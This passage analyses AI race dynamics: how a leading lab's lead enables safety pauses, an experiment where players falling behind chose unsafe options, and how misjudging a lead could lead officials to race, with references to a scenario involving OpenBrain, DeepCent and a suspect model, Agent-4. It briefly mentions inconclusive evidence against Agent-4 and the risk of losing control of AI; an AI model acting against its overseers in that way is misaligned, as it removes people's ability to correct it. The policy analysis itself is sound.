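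In the pattern the paper studies, a company that is behind always races. The leader races to a chosen distance above the safe level, then pauses until either safety research or its rival catches up. With a lead of *L* months, it can pause for up to *L* months. If safety research raises the safe level at a fraction *g* of the pace of full-speed development, a pause of *L* months reduces the excess by *g* × *L* months of development. At *g* = 0.5, an eight-month lead can offset four months of full-speed development above the safe level, and a two-month lead can offset one. Speeding up safety research would therefore help as much as lengthening the lead by the same proportion.

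In the model, the companies also pause when neither leads, provided they are not too far above the safe level, because each knows that if it resumed racing, the other would too. Pausing is easier to sustain when safety research is fast, the danger is high, and the companies care enough about the future. OpenBrain's leaders aren't convinced that the danger is high, because they think the evidence against Agent-4 is inconclusive. As long as they think so, a longer lead gives them little reason to stop.

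*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (July 2026) tested how people behave in a simplified race. Players could develop safely or unsafely, and the unsafe option offered speed and a chance to catch up. Players responded to what their opponent had done in the previous round, and those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often. This supports Anthropic's view that the leader has more room to be careful. But it also suggests that Chinese companies would take more risks if America pulled further ahead, as DeepCent does with its quick fix in the slowdown ending. People playing a game can't tell us much about how governments would act, but a larger lead may not reduce the total danger if it makes one side safer and the other more reckless.

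It is hard to tell from OpenAI's behavior whether a larger lead makes a company more willing to slow down. OpenAI held GPT-4 back for seven months when it had little competition, and it paused parts of its work on Astra in August 2026 when it had a lot. Only the Astra pause slowed development, so the more relevant restraint came when the race was closer. Two cases can't settle the question, but they suggest that a frightening discovery can matter more than a comfortable lead.

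### Acting on the wrong number

The committee has to decide how long to slow down based on its estimate of OpenBrain's lead. If the lead is eight months but everyone thinks it is two, the committee might choose to race when OpenBrain could have rebuilt its AI and still been at least five months ahead. If the committee instead mistakes a two-month lead for an eight-month one, it might begin an eight-month pause, and DeepCent would pass OpenBrain in the second or third month. The committee might not notice, since DeepCent doesn't need to announce its best model.

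A government that underestimates its lead could lose control of an AI that it had time to fix. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials who can't accept falling behind might tolerate a double-digit percentage risk of losing control. Press reports about the lag would affect how much risk they thought they had to take. In July 2026, newspapers described America's lead as a matter of weeks. An official who believed that would have rejected even a 60-day wait, although America's lead in internal models was probably several times as long.

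A company that compares itself only with China is more likely to make the opposite mistake. Its managers might correctly believe they are seven months ahead of every Chinese lab and plan a six-month pause, then lose first place to an American competitor within weeks. Unless that competitor was also careful, the pause would do little for safety.

Armstrong and colleagues found that, in their model, the risk of disaster rises as teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities, because a team that can see it is just behind knows that a small cut in safety would put it in front. But *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* describes a game by Fudenberg and Koh in which hidden capabilities make it harder for companies to keep holding back. The difference is that Armstrong's teams choose once, while companies in the newer game can watch each other and respond. In a race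 without an agreement, a more accurate estimate of the lag could encourage the follower to take more risks. If both sides have agreed to slow down, though, each needs to see that the other is doing so.

China's beliefs matter as much as America's. In the slowdown ending, China has caught up by December 2027, but its leaders expect to fall permanently behind because America has merged its compute. They want both sides to slow down and are considering war if America refuses. Diplomats discuss a pause, a shared project and an international inspection body. Engineers on both sides think they could verify a deal, but the two governments aren't convinced and agree on nothing.
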